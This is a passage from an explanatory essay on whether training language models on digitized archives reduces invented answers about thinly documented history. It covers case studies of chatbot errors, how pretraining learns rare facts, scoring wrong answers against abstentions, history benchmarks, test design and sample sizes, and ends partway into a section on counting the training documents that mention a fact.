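# Adding archives to AI training data: does it reduce invented answers about thinly documented history?

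## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Large language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, are programs that learn to predict text from very large collections of documents. They sometimes state false things as fluently as true ones. A false statement that a model presents as fact is called a hallucination. Declining to answer, or answering "I don't know", is called an abstention and is often the better outcome. Hallucinations are most common on subjects that few documents mention. History is full of such subjects, because much of the written record sits in archives, old newspapers and out-of-print books that nobody has put online. Historians, librarians and AI developers therefore often propose digitizing the archives and training models on them, which should make hallucinations rarer.

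### Four answers about one book

*Der Giftpilz* ("The Poisonous Mushroom") is an antisemitic German children's book from 1938. Its exact date matters to historians because the annexation of Austria and the November pogrom happened in the same year. In *The Presence of Absence*, an essay for the Royal Historical Society's blog, Waddington (2026) describes asking ChatGPT for the date.

The first answer named Julius Streicher, the book's publisher, as its author, though Ernst Hiemer wrote it. After Waddington objected, ChatGPT corrected the error and mentioned an entry about the book in the diary of Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister. Waddington checked, and the entry was real. In a later session, ChatGPT's output stated that Goebbels had never mentioned the book. In another, it gave a link to a supposedly scholarly resource that was in fact a neo-Nazi edition on the Internet Archive,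 with a preface honouring Streicher as a martyr.

Missing data alone doesn't explain this case very well. Calvin University's *Der Giftpilz*, an open web page, quotes Goebbels' entry for 29 May 1938 ("Terrible stuff") and names Hiemer as the author. *Toxic Reading*, a 2025 open-access chapter on the book, also credits Hiemer and puts the print run at 40,000 copies over four editions. Perhaps none of this reached ChatGPT's training data, but ChatGPT did produce the diary reference once, so the reversal needs some other explanation, such as a web search in only one of the sessions or randomness in how the model generates text. The neo-Nazi edition did exist, as digitized text in a large online library. The false part was the description of it as scholarly, which more digitized text would not obviously have prevented.

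Archivists see the same failures in the enquiries they receive. McQuirter, reference archivist at the Hagley Museum and Library in Delaware, reports a sharp rise in enquiries prompted by chatbots in *AI for Archival Research?* (2026). Some of this is welcome, because it brings in researchers who had never noticed Hagley's collections. But the chatbots also list material that staff have not yet processed and material that does not exist, so McQuirter asks researchers to check every find against Hagley's own databases. The International Committee of the Red Cross gives a similar warning about invented catalogue numbers in its *Important notice*. The Library of Virginia estimates that ChatGPT generates 15 percent of the reference questions it receives by email, according to Vergano's *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals*. Sarah Falls of that library told Vergano that it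 is much harder to prove that a unique record doesn't exist. Researchers can look for an article in a journal's table of contents, but they have no such list for a letter in an uncatalogued box.

### The claim, taken apart

"Training on archives reduces hallucination" sounds like one claim, but it needs four things to be true:

1. The text exists in a digital form that a machine can read.
2. The text enters the training corpus, meaning all the text on which a developer trains the model.
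3. The model learns the facts in the text.
4. Having learned them, the model invents less.

Each depends on the one before, and each can fail without the others.

Some historical sources are not available in digital form. The historian Jordan Sand teaches a passage about the 1944 Battle of Saipan from one of them, the diary of a Japanese schoolgirl, "Setsuko S." Her family printed it privately in 2019, and the text is not online. In *AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine*, Sand (2026) reports asking three chatbots what she wrote about Saipan. Gemini Pro said she was a typist on the island and gave a sentence by an unidentified Japanese soldier as the opening of her diary. ChatGPT invented several lines of quotation. She was actually in the Japanese countryside and never went to Saipan. According to Sand, the chatbots placed her in the battle because nearly all English-language text connecting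 Japan with Saipan is about it.

Digitization can also be incomplete. Sanjurjo (2026), in *The Machine's Silences*, describes a year of reading nineteenth-century prison logbooks from Havana with an AI model that transcribes the handwriting. The model is mostly accurate, but when it fails it usually leaves something out, such as a marginal note, a second offence, or the line recording a prisoner's death. An omission goes unnoticed unless someone checks the original page. A corpus could therefore contain "the Havana registers" and still lack the fact that somebody later asks about.

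Digital text may also be left out of the corpus because a licence forbids its use or a developer's quality filter removes it. Waddington describes training data as itself an archive, the product of decisions about what to record, what to digitize and which languages and institutions to count.

Sand's small test gives a reason to doubt the last link, from learning to inventing less, which people take for granted more often than the others. Sand asked three chatbots the same question about the same offline text, Setsuko's diary. Two made something up, while the third, DeepSeek, answered that it knew of no widely known public record of the diary. A model therefore hallucinates when it lacks knowledge and answers anyway. Sand is properly cautious about drawing general conclusions from one quick search, but one case is enough to show that the ICRC went too far in warning that such tools cannot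 indicate that no information exists. The case also raises a problem for adding archives to training data, because a model could learn Setsuko's diary perfectly and still invent the contents of the next diary.

### How a model comes to hold a fact

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. Software cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The penalty for each prediction, called the loss, is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. Suppose a document reads "*Der Giftpilz* was written by Ernst Hiemer". If the model gives "Ernst" a probability of 1 percent, the loss is about 4.6. At 90 percent, it is about 0.1. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, so that "Ernst" becomes a little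 more probable after those words. It repeats this across the entire corpus.

A model stores the fact that Hiemer was the author only as a tendency of its weights, and training adjusts the weights toward a rare fact only a few times. In their research survey, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) point out that a fact's expected effect on the weights is proportional to its share of the corpus, and that later updates from more common material can overwrite it. They also note that a model can often achieve a low loss by guessing something generic. In their example, it learns that a person born in eighteenth-century France was probably a peasant, but never learns about the individual. Streicher's name is a similarly good guess for the author of anything his publishing house released. This may be why ChatGPT named the wrong author, though only OpenAI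 could check.

In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) tested how many times a model must see a fact to learn it. They mixed biographies of 20,000 invented people into a billion tokens of educational web text, with each person appearing between 1 and 256 times, and trained small models from scratch. The models rarely learned facts they had seen eight times or fewer. Recall rose from 20 to 80 percent as exposures increased from roughly 10 to 100. These figures come from a model with about 42 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so the thresholds should not be applied to commercial chatbots.

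Lu and Zhang's main result carries over better because it concerns average loss, which developers monitor. They trained the same model twice on the same data, once with 16-bit arithmetic and once with 4-bit. The final losses on held-out web text differed by about 2 percent, but the 4-bit model needed 1.52 times as many exposures to reach the same recall. Rare facts barely affect average loss because they make up so little of the text. In a corpus of ten trillion tokens, a twenty-token sentence is two trillionths of the total. A developer could therefore add an archive and see the loss improve without knowing whether the model had learned the archive's contents.

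Something similar happens in continued pretraining, where a developer trains a finished model further on new text (the likely route for most archival projects). In one experiment in *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), a small Llama model was trained on the same documents 100 times. Its predictions of the text kept improving until they levelled off, but its recall of the facts peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed. Models learned little or nothing about seldom-mentioned people and places, including several that none of the models retained.

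Models can also forget facts. *Facts in Stats* (2025) summarizes earlier work in which researchers inserted fictional facts during pretraining and tracked the probabilities the model assigned to them. Each exposure raised a fact's probability slightly, but the gain decayed unless the fact appeared again. Frequency doesn't fully determine which facts a model learns or keeps, however. The experiments in *LMEnt* (2025) tracked real facts over intervals of 20,000 training steps. Models newly learned about 8 percent of the facts that appeared in one to ten passages per interval, and forgot about 5 percent of those that appeared more than a thousand times. So models can learn rare facts, but not reliably.

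Language matters as well, which is bad news for archives outside English. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, inserted 2,048 made-up facts into bilingual training data and controlled how often each appeared in each language. They then fitted a line,

accuracy in language A = α + β<sub>A</sub>·N<sub>A</sub> + β<sub>B</sub>·N<sub>B</sub>,

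where the N's count exposures in each language, so that β<sub>B</sub>/β<sub>A</sub> is the worth of one foreign exposure in units of one native exposure. For English and Arabic, averaged over both directions, it was 0.9 percent. In other words, a fact would have to appear about a hundred times in Arabic to help as much as one English appearance. A model of seven billion parameters, some twenty times larger, still managed only 5.9 percent. The researchers found that separate vocabularies of tokens suffice to cause the problem, even between two copies of English. Languages that share many tokens with English, such as Spanish, probably suffer less, but an Ottoman or Chinese archive could enter the corpus in full and do very little for someone who asks in English.

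### Recall, retrieval and sparse topics

In closed-book recall, a model answers only from its weights. In retrieval, software first finds relevant documents, by web search or in a prepared collection, and the model answers with those documents in its input. The same model can perform very differently in the two settings. *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery* (Humphries, 2026) describes how OpenAI's model identified the maker of an anonymous 1808 sketchbook at Yale in 22 minutes, after Humphries had worked on the question for many hours without success. The model read publicly available sources, formed a hypothesis, and predicted that a little-known document in a paper archive would confirm it, and the document did confirm it. The result is not evidence that the model had the answer in its weights, because nobody had written the answer down.

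Tests of whether archival training worked should be run with search off. With search on, a correct answer may come from a page the model just found, and a wrong one may come from a bad page, so neither is much evidence about the effect of the added training text. The consumer chatbots that historians complain about often mix search with what the model learned in training, so their failures are hard to trace to either.

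A sparse or "long tail" topic is a subject or fact that appears in very few training documents. The number of such documents predicts fairly well whether a model can recall the fact. A topic can be historically important, or have many surviving paper records, and still be sparse. Badhe and colleagues use the phrase "Forgotten Past" for historical knowledge with little presence on the present-day web, and note that the gap is largest for places whose records were digitized late. Sparseness depends more on the particular fact than on the general subject. Goebbels is among the most heavily documented people of the twentieth century, but his one remark about one children's book is sparse. Setsuko's diary is also sparse, and the chatbots filled the gap with material from the well-documented Battle of Saipan. A test that asks only about well-known subjects, or only about obscure ones, would miss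 this sort of error.

### Authentic and accurate

People who propose archives as a remedy for invented answers usually call them authoritative, which can mean either that a record is what it claims to be or that its contents are true. The Society of American Archivists defines *authenticity* as being genuine and free from tampering, and notes that authenticity alone does not make a record's contents reliable. It defines *accuracy* as the degree to which something is correct and free of error or distortion, including distortion by omission. The archival theorist Luciana Duranti argues in *Reliability and Authenticity* that proving a record authentic makes it no more reliable than it was when it was created.

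The Soviet report on the Katyn massacre shows that an authentic document can be false. In April 1943 German troops found mass graves of Polish officers in the Katyn forest near Smolensk. A German-organized medical commission dated the killings to 1940, when the Soviet Union controlled the area, and German propagandists made heavy use of the finding. After the Red Army retook Smolensk, the Soviet Special Commission (1944) published a report blaming "the German fascist invaders". It names eight commission members and five forensic experts, and it quotes villagers who describe trucks, shots and bloodstained uniforms in the late summer of 1941. Soviet prosecutors submitted it at Nuremberg as exhibit USSR-54.

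It was false. According to the US National Archives, a committee of the US House of Representatives concluded unanimously in the early 1950s that the Soviet secret police, the NKVD, had carried out the executions. Gregory writes in *Lenin's Brain* that the Soviets' own archives document a cover-up that began with Stalin's execution order of 5 March 1940.

Duranti would let a reader presume that a record is truthful if it is complete in form, comes out of a controlled procedure and has survived intact. The commission's report looks impressive on the first two counts. But Duranti also requires the maker to have a duty or an interest in getting the facts right. The report's maker had neither, and a reader could not tell this from the wording.

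Pretraining has no built-in check of this kind. Training on the commission's report lowers the loss by making a model better at predicting the report's sentences, including the false claim that Germans shot the Poles in 1941. Whether the model then treats that claim as fact depends on what else is in the corpus. A model that has learned the report thoroughly could correctly answer "What did the Soviet commission conclude in 1944?" and still get "Who killed the Polish officers at Katyn?" wrong.

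Errors in archives are usually much more mundane than this. An online catalogue record from the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, for a page from *Der Giftpilz*, names the correct author but gives the date of creation as 1935, which is three years too early and probably a cataloguing mistake. Waddington was asking ChatGPT about that same date, and a model that had learned the museum's record faithfully would have got it wrong.

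## How to measure invented answers on thinly documented history

To find out whether adding an archive makes a model invent less, a tester asks factual questions of versions trained with and without the archive, then counts the results. Many comparisons go wrong in the counting because "hallucination rate" is used for several different measures, two of which can move in opposite directions on the same set of answers.

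### Three outcomes, four scores

When a question has one right answer, a model can give that answer, give a wrong one, or abstain. Most scoreboards rank models on accuracy alone, which treats wrong answers and abstentions the same. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* criticizes this practice. An invented box number for a company's records may send a historian on a wasted trip to the archive, whereas "I don't know" would prompt them to write to the archivist. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of models on Australian clinical policy, uses confident errors as its main safety measure for a similar reason. A clinic can pass a declined question to a person but has no signal that a confident error needs checking.

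Accuracy alone can hide large differences in how often models give wrong answers. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-4o-mini got 8.6 percent of them right and o1-mini got 8.1 percent. But GPT-4o-mini got 90.5 percent wrong and o1-mini only 63.4 percent, because o1-mini abstained on more than a quarter of the questions.

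Four scores follow from the numbers of correct answers (*c*), wrong answers (*w*), abstentions (*a*) and total questions (*n*). For example, before training on an archive, a model might get 20 of 100 questions right, get 70 wrong and abstain on 10. Afterwards, it might get 35 right, get 60 wrong and abstain on 5.

| Score | Formula | Before | After | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
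| Accuracy | *c* / *n* | 20% | 35% | How many of these facts can the model recall? |
| Share of wrong answers | *w* / *n* | 70% | 60% | How often does a user who asks come away with something false? |
| Accuracy among attempted answers | *c* / (*c* + *w*) | 22.2% | 36.8% | When the model does answer, how far can a user trust it? |
| Wrong answers among those not correct | *w* / (*w* + *a*) | 87.5% | 92.3% | When the model lacks the right answer, how often does it give a wrong one instead of abstaining? |

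The first three scores improve and the last gets worse. The archive may have made the model bluff more, but the totals can't show whether it did. Suppose the model learned the answers to ten questions it used to get wrong and five on which it used to abstain, and behaved as before on the other 85. This would produce the totals in the table, and the last score would rise only because half of the model's earlier abstentions became correct answers and left the denominator. The totals would be the same if the model had instead learned fifteen answers it used to get wrong and started giving false answers to five questions on which it used to abstain, but in that case it would be bluffing more.

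To tell these cases apart, a tester has to keep the outcome of every question, before and after, and compare the two models on the questions that neither gets right. The example has 65 such questions. In the harmless case, both models answer 60 of them wrong. In the other case, the number of wrong answers rises from 55 to 60.

The share of wrong answers should be the main measure of whether archives reduce invented answers, because it reflects how often users receive false answers. A model can bring that share to zero by never answering, so an evaluation also has to report accuracy.

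### Published rates and their denominators

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all those not fully correct, including partly correct ones. The rate comes from its AA-Omniscience test, which has 6,000 questions from 42 fields (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). Models get no documents or tools and are told to answer only when confident. A newsletter article, *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns From Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks*, described the rate as "incorrect answers divided by total answers" and reported 54 percent accuracy and an 88 percent rate for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Those can't both be shares of all answers, because they add up to 142 percent. The 88 percent applies to the 46 percent of questions that the model did not get right, so it was wrong on about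 40 in every hundred.

GPT-5 had a lower hallucination rate, 81 percent, on the original version of the test. But its accuracy was 39 percent, so it gave false answers to about 49 questions in a hundred. As in the worked example, the model with the higher hallucination rate gave fewer false answers.

A single score can combine the counts by penalizing wrong answers. Wei and colleagues suggest one point for a correct answer, nothing for an abstention and minus *p* for a wrong one. A model that is right with probability *q* then has an expected score of *q* − *p*(1 − *q*) if it answers, which is above zero only when *q* is greater than *p*/(1 + *p*). With *p* = 1, which Jackson and colleagues chose, answering raises the expected score when *q* is above 50 percent, and with *p* = 9 when it is above 90 percent. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) includes in its comparison of scoring schemes the classroom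 rule for multiple choice, which deducts 1/(*N* − 1) for a wrong choice among *N* options. The threshold is then 1/*N*, so a blind guess breaks even and any better guess raises the expected score. That is too lenient for archival reference work. Setting *p* at 9 suits someone who thinks that one invented citation cancels nine good ones.

The separate counts are needed whatever the value of *p*. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that abstained on every question would have scored zero and come fourth among the 36 they tested. In the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, different models lead on accuracy and net score (correct minus wrong). Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68 percent, and a net score of 46, which implies about 22 wrong answers in a hundred. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and gave wrong answers to 11 percent of the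 questions it did not get right, which implies about 59 right and 5 wrong in a hundred. A researcher who checks every answer might prefer Fable, but a library that puts a chatbot on its website would be better off with Carbon.

### Why general fact tests miss archives

SimpleQA and its successors select questions in a way that excludes archival facts, which limits their use for measuring invented answers about thinly documented history. Wei and colleagues kept a question in SimpleQA only if two people working separately reached the same answer and their sources came from at least two different websites. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) required every answer in its closed-book test to appear in Wikipedia, so that every model would have had a fair chance to learn it. That requirement makes sense for ranking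 models, but a fact from a single letter in a single archive would fail both benchmarks' criteria. A developer could therefore add an archive to the training data, teach the model everything in it, and see no change in either score.

The same designers also preferred questions that existing models got wrong, to keep the tests hard. If a test of an archive uses only questions that the old model failed, a retrained model will look better even if the archive taught it nothing, because some of the old failures were bad luck and won't recur.

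Models also have to be tested with search off, as in any test of recall. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a cleaned-up version of the SimpleQA question set, reports that models with tools score almost perfectly on it.

### Benchmarks made for history

The broadest history benchmark is HiST-LLM, which Hauser, Kondor and colleagues present in *Large Language Models’ Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)*. They made it from part of the Seshat Global History Databank, which researchers have been compiling with historians and archaeologists since 2011. That part has about 36,000 data points on more than 600 past societies, most from between the Neolithic and the Industrial Revolution. Each question names a society, a period and a feature, such as writing, and offers four answers: present, absent, inferred present and inferred absent. The "inferred" answers are for cases where scholars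 have only indirect evidence.

In August 2024 Hauser and colleagues put the questions to seven models and scored the results by balanced accuracy, which is the share of right answers calculated separately for each of the four possible answers and then averaged. The scores ran from 33.6 percent for Llama-3.1-8B to 46.0 percent for GPT-4-Turbo, and random guessing gives 25. "Present" is the right answer 47 percent of the time, so a model that always chose it would have a raw accuracy of 47 percent but a balanced accuracy of 25. The choice of measure also affects the ranking. In the answer-by-answer record at Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM*, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4-Turbo are level at about 53 percent raw accuracy, but GPT-4-Turbo leads by five points on balanced accuracy.

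GPT-4-Turbo did best on some of the oldest societies, with 55.3 percent for 8000 to 6000 BCE, and worst on the most recent period, 1500 to 2000 CE, with 38.7 percent. Hauser and colleagues suggest that models cope well with the limited knowledge of early periods but struggle with the complexity of later ones. Early societies may also be easier to guess about. A model can say that a village of 7000 BCE had no written law code without knowing anything about that particular village. Badhe and colleagues described this kind of generic guess with their French peasant. A test of thinly documented history therefore has to ask for names, dates and amounts that a generic guess won't get right.

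HiST-LLM's numbers are also old. The Stanford record still lists only the seven original models, and *Reasoning4Sciences*, a review from June 2026, found no systematic tests of how reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, perform on historical tasks. Hauser and colleagues leave a human baseline to future work. A worse problem for measuring invented answers is that the format has no "don't know" option. Every answer that isn't correct counts as wrong, so the test can't show whether a model has learned to abstain.

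The Polish school-leaving exam, the Matura, has a human baseline. *Lost in Historical Time?* (Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the history papers from 2023, 2024 and 2025, which contain 112 questions plus essays, and ran each question three times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96.6 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.2, against an average of 44.1 for human candidates. The top two did about equally well on Polish and world history, but the other six scored between 2.3 and 10.8 points lower on the Polish questions. This fits the idea that weaker models lose more accuracy on nationally specific material, but with only about 55 questions on each side, a few hard ones could account for much of the gap.

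The Matura also measures something other than recall. Nearly every task supplies source material, and the official answers have been online for years. Many of the remaining errors have little to do with missing facts. On the hardest question, six of the eight models ordered the documents by the events they describe and ignored who had written them and when. The essay scores don't help with counting inventions. Where the task called for a counter-argument, essays that argued the wrong side averaged 14.68 points out of 15, and those that argued the right side averaged 14.69.

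ProHist-Bench is much harder. For *Can LLMs Act as Historians?*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had historians write 400 questions on the Chinese imperial examinations, with 10,891 scoring criteria. Some criteria add points, and others deduct them for faults such as factual errors and invented content. The score is the points earned minus the deductions, as a percentage of the points available. On the questions about terms, facts and historical reasoning, the best of 18 models, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, scored 28.14 with a standard prompt. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 36.10 with a prompt written for professional historical work.

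When a model scores 28 out of 100, most of the lost points come from omissions, so the score does not mean that 72 percent of the output was invented. Gemini 3 Pro met only about a quarter of the criteria for organizing facts, but it lost points on only about 5 percent of items in the penalty category that models triggered most often. Llama 4 Scout lost points in that category on 29 percent of items. Penalty rates are more useful here than the total score, because a long answer with ten facts and two inventions can get the same total as a short answer with no inventions.

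Gao and colleagues compared the models with about 20 history professors and doctoral students, some working from memory and some with books open. The best models were competitive on reasoning and on examination-style essays, but far behind the open-book historians on terms and facts. The study used another model, DeepSeek-R1, for scoring, and its marks correlated at 0.77 with historians' marks on 50 sample answers. That is good enough to rank models whose scores are far apart, but probably not to detect a change of two or three points. Expert questions can also contain errors. An example question in the paper dates the 46th year of the Qianlong emperor's reign to 1749 instead of 1781.

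The three benchmarks give very different impressions of how well models know history. *Benchmarking as Source Criticism* (Hutchinson, 2026) compares five such tests and finds that scores fall sharply when testers move from questions that may be in the training data to questions that aren't, from Western to global history, and from multiple choice to open answers. All three changes bring a test closer to what archives hold. The paper's further claim, that historical reasoning is beyond frontier models, looks less convincing after GPT-6.2 Astra's work on the Yale sketchbook.

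### Writing questions from local sources

Most factual question sets are in English, and an easy way to get one in another language is to translate it. Yandex, the Russian search company, decided against this. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), its technical report on a new model, argues that the history, geography and culture people need to know differ from country to country, and that a translated test keeps the original country's selection, so a translated American quiz would ask Russians about America. The choice of questions seems to matter. Nemotron-3-Super, an open model from Nvidia, got 89.8 percent on TriviaQA, an English trivia set, and beat Yandex's model by more than ten points. On Yandex's harder Russian test, it got 54.5 percent and trailed by thirteen points.

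Yandex built WikiWebFacts, the simpler of its two Russian sets, partly from articles in Russian-language online encyclopedias that often came up in Yandex searches. A language model extracted facts from the articles and drafted questions with answers. Human annotators checked that each question was valid, that its answer was unambiguous and that both agreed with the article. Another part came from real search queries that had short factual answers.

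HardMultiQA started from what people had asked Yandex's chatbot. Many of those requests had no clear right answer, so editors identified the knowledge behind each one and wrote a new question about it. One user had asked why people had lived around Barsova Gora, an archaeological site in western Siberia, for 7,000 years. The editors' question lists five names of peoples, says that three of them can refer to the same people, and asks for the other two. To answer, a model needs to know that "Ostyaks" is an older name for the Khanty, which a translated quiz is unlikely to cover. Other questions ask for a complete list or for the error in a short passage. Different editors then answered every question independently, and questions they disagreed on went back for review. A similar check on a related set of medical and legal questions led to corrections in about 20 percent of cases, which suggests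 that having one archivist write the whole test is risky.

Someone testing an archive can copy nearly all of this except the choice of topics. Yandex deliberately avoided overrepresenting obscure facts and favoured subjects that many users look up, but a test of an archive needs facts that few people search for and few documents mention.

### A fair test of one archive

Suppose a national library has digitized a run of provincial newspapers and wants to know whether adding them to a model's training reduces invented answers about the province. The library needs two models that start from the same weights and are trained the same way, including the later tuning to follow instructions, except that one gets the newspapers and the other gets control text with the same number of tokens. Comparing the new model with last year's won't show the effect of the newspapers, because other things will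 have changed too.

The control model and the newspaper model have to be trained on the same number of tokens, because additional training on any text changes a model, and because in training from scratch each newspaper token replaces a token of other text. Yandex trained each version on two trillion tokens when it tested its new data. The control text should also resemble the archive in language, period, genre and OCR quality. If the control text were modern web pages, the newspaper model might do better only because it had been trained on old spelling.

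One good design trains two models on different archives, such as newspapers from two provinces. Each model then serves as the control for the other, because every question about either province compares a model that had the relevant archive with one that didn't.

The questions fall into groups that test different things:

- **Questions written from the archive** show whether the model learned its contents. The writers should work from the same transcription that goes into training, and then check the page image. If the transcription left something out, as in Sanjurjo's Havana registers, a wrong answer is a fault in digitization and says little about training.
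- **Questions on unrelated sparse topics** show whether the effect spreads. A model that has learned a province's newspapers might also become readier to answer about places it knows nothing of.
- **Questions with no answer** have abstention as the only good outcome. Every answer that supplies the missing detail is an invention, so this group gives the cleanest measure of all.

Writing a question with no answer is difficult because, as Sarah Falls of the Library of Virginia noted, unique records are hard to rule out. Testers can avoid this problem by using a closed series. If a prison register stops at entry 1,200, the tester can ask for the name in entry 1,340. If a strike stopped a newspaper from printing on a certain day, the tester can ask for that day's lead story. Testers should mix these questions with answerable ones of the same form, or a model may learn from the wording which ones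 to refuse.

The record can contain errors, such as the Holocaust museum's date for *Der Giftpilz*, so the answer key should have one column for what the source states and another for what historians accept. A false answer that matches the source is an inherited error, which needs a different fix from an invented answer.

Researchers must keep the test questions out of the training data. Yandex searched its corpus for strings of words that overlapped with its school tests and deleted the matching text. Researchers testing the effect of archives can't use this method unchanged, because deleting every passage that contains an answer would remove the facts being tested. They have to exclude the questions and any question-and-answer pairs based on them, but keep the newspaper articles that contain the answers.

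Short answers are easiest to grade. Wei and colleagues used a ChatGPT model as the grader and disagreed with two of the 300 verdicts they read. They count an answer that names the wrong person as wrong even if the model adds that it isn't sure, and this rule is worth adopting. Where answers fit fixed fields for day, month, year and surname, as in *AusClinBench*, no grader model is needed, though historical answers need agreed rules for variant spellings and for the Julian and Gregorian calendars. These methods don't measure accuracy in a long answer with a dozen claims and three citations. Wei and colleagues call that an open question, so a library that cares about long answers should check a sample by hand.

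### How many questions

Small tests can't detect the improvements that an archive is likely to bring. The usual formula for comparing two proportions, *p*₁ and *p*₂, gives the number of questions per arm as

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5 percent, the risk of reporting a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to a power of 80 percent, the chance of detecting a real difference of the given size. For a rise in accuracy from 25 to 30 percent, the bracket is 0.1875 + 0.21 = 0.3975, the squared difference is 0.0025, and *n* comes to about 1,250 questions. A rise from 25 to 35 percent needs only about 325, because doubling the difference cuts the number of questions needed to roughly a quarter.

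By this standard, the worked example's 100 questions are too few to support its most important claim, that wrong answers fell. If each model had answered its own separate set of 100, the rise in accuracy from 20 to 35 percent would pass the usual test of significance (*p* ≈ 0.02), but the fall in wrong answers from 70 to 60 percent would not (*p* ≈ 0.14). Detecting that fall reliably takes about 350 questions per model. Published benchmarks vary widely in size. Cheng and colleagues' closed-book test has 2,104 questions, which gives a margin of error of about two points on a score. The Matura has 112, and running each one three times reduces the effect of randomness in a model's answers but doesn't test any more history.

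Giving both models the same questions and comparing their answers question by question greatly reduces the number of questions needed. Suppose adding the archive changes 10 percent of answers from not correct to correct and 5 percent from correct to not correct, a net gain of five points. About 470 questions are then enough to detect the gain, because the comparison can ignore questions that both models or neither model answered correctly.

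The test needs more questions if several come from the same document, because their results tend to be correlated. A model that learned one fact from a diary has probably learned others. With 25 questions from each document and a modest correlation of 0.05 between them, 1,250 questions carry only as much information as about 570 independent ones, so it is better to write a few questions on each of many documents than many questions on a few. Results also vary between training runs, and adding questions can't correct for that. If the library can afford it, it should train the control model twice with different random seeds. If the two control models differ by four points, a five-point gain from adding the newspapers is very little evidence that they helped.

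## How to find out why a model lacks a fact

Suppose a model names the wrong person as editor of a provincial newspaper in 1887. A test can show that the answer is wrong, but not why the model lacks the right one. There are three possible causes: the developer never collected a text that gives the editor's name, the developer collected one but discarded it while cleaning the data, or the model trained on one but didn't learn the name from it.

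Each cause needs its own remedy, usually carried out by different people. Scanning more newspapers is a waste of money if a quality filter deletes the scans, and improving the filter doesn't help if nobody has scanned the newspapers.

| Cause | Evidence for it | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer never collected the text | The answer is missing from the raw text that the developer gathered | Digitize, license or crawl the source |
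| The developer collected the text and filtered it out | The answer is in the raw text but missing from the final corpus | Change the filter |
| The text was in the corpus and the model did not learn the fact | The answer is in the final corpus, but the model gets it wrong with search off | Make the model meet the fact more often or in more forms |

Only the developer can check all three rows for a commercial chatbot, because companies don't publish their training text. Most of the evidence therefore comes from open models, whose makers release the training text along with the weights.

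### Counting the documents that mention a fact

The best-known method dates from 2023. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, asked whether a model's accuracy on a question depends on the number of "relevant documents", meaning training documents that mention both the subject of the question and its answer. They counted these documents as follows:

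1. They ran entity-linking software over five training corpora. The software finds names in a text and attaches a standard identifier to each, so that a document about "Dante" and one about "Dante Alighieri" both point to the same poet. Processing 2.1 terabytes took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.
2. They ran the same software on questions and answers from two existing sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. "In what city was the poet Dante born?" yields the pair Dante and Florence.
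3. They counted the documents in each corpus that contain both members of the pair.
4. They put the questions to models with no documents supplied, grouped the questions by count (1 to 10 documents, 10 to 100 and so on) and calculated the accuracy of each group.

On TriviaQA, accuracy rose steeply with the number of relevant documents. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25 percent of questions correctly when each had around 10 relevant documents, and more than 55 percent when each had around 10,000. Larger models also did better. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, BLOOM-176B was over four times as accurate as the smallest BLOOM model, which has 560 million parameters.

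Some documents counted as relevant to a question don't contain its answer. Kandpal and colleagues read one document for each of 300 TriviaQA questions and found that 33 percent contained enough to answer the question. Another 27 percent contained some useful information, such as the name of the Chrysler Building's architect but not the building's height record. If those rates hold for rare subjects, only three or four of every ten relevant documents state the answer.

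Counting only mentions of the subject takes less work, but it fails for rarely documented facts, which matter most here. Among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, neither the number of documents naming the subject nor the number naming the answer correlated with accuracy. Goebbels' remark about *Der Giftpilz* is a fact of this kind.

Kandpal and colleagues found evidence that rare questions are not simply harder. Human annotators who had the background text in front of them were most accurate on the Natural Questions items with the fewest relevant documents, which is the opposite of the models' pattern.

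### Removing the documents and training again

A correlation between document counts and accuracy could have a hidden cause, so Kandpal and colleagues ran an experiment. They trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a large corpus of English web pages. They then picked 100 TriviaQA questions from each range of document counts, deleted every document relevant to those questions, and trained a second model on the rest. The deletions removed about 30 percent of the corpus.

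The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. On questions that had few, the two models scored about the same, because the first model already did badly on them. The experiment is therefore good evidence that thousands of documents cause a model to recall a common fact, but much weaker evidence about sparse facts, which are the ones an archive would supply. It also tested removing documents, whereas someone with an archive wants to know the effect of adding a handful.

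Lu and Zhang partly fill this gap by controlling the number of exposures at the low end, but they used only invented biographies and very small models.

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, tested both removal and addition in a realistic corpus. They used OLMo 2, an open model whose makers published its training data, the order of that data and saved copies of the weights from along the way. This let them go back to an early point in training, change some of the documents and rerun the next stretch. For facts such as "Paris is the capital of France", they tried three changes:

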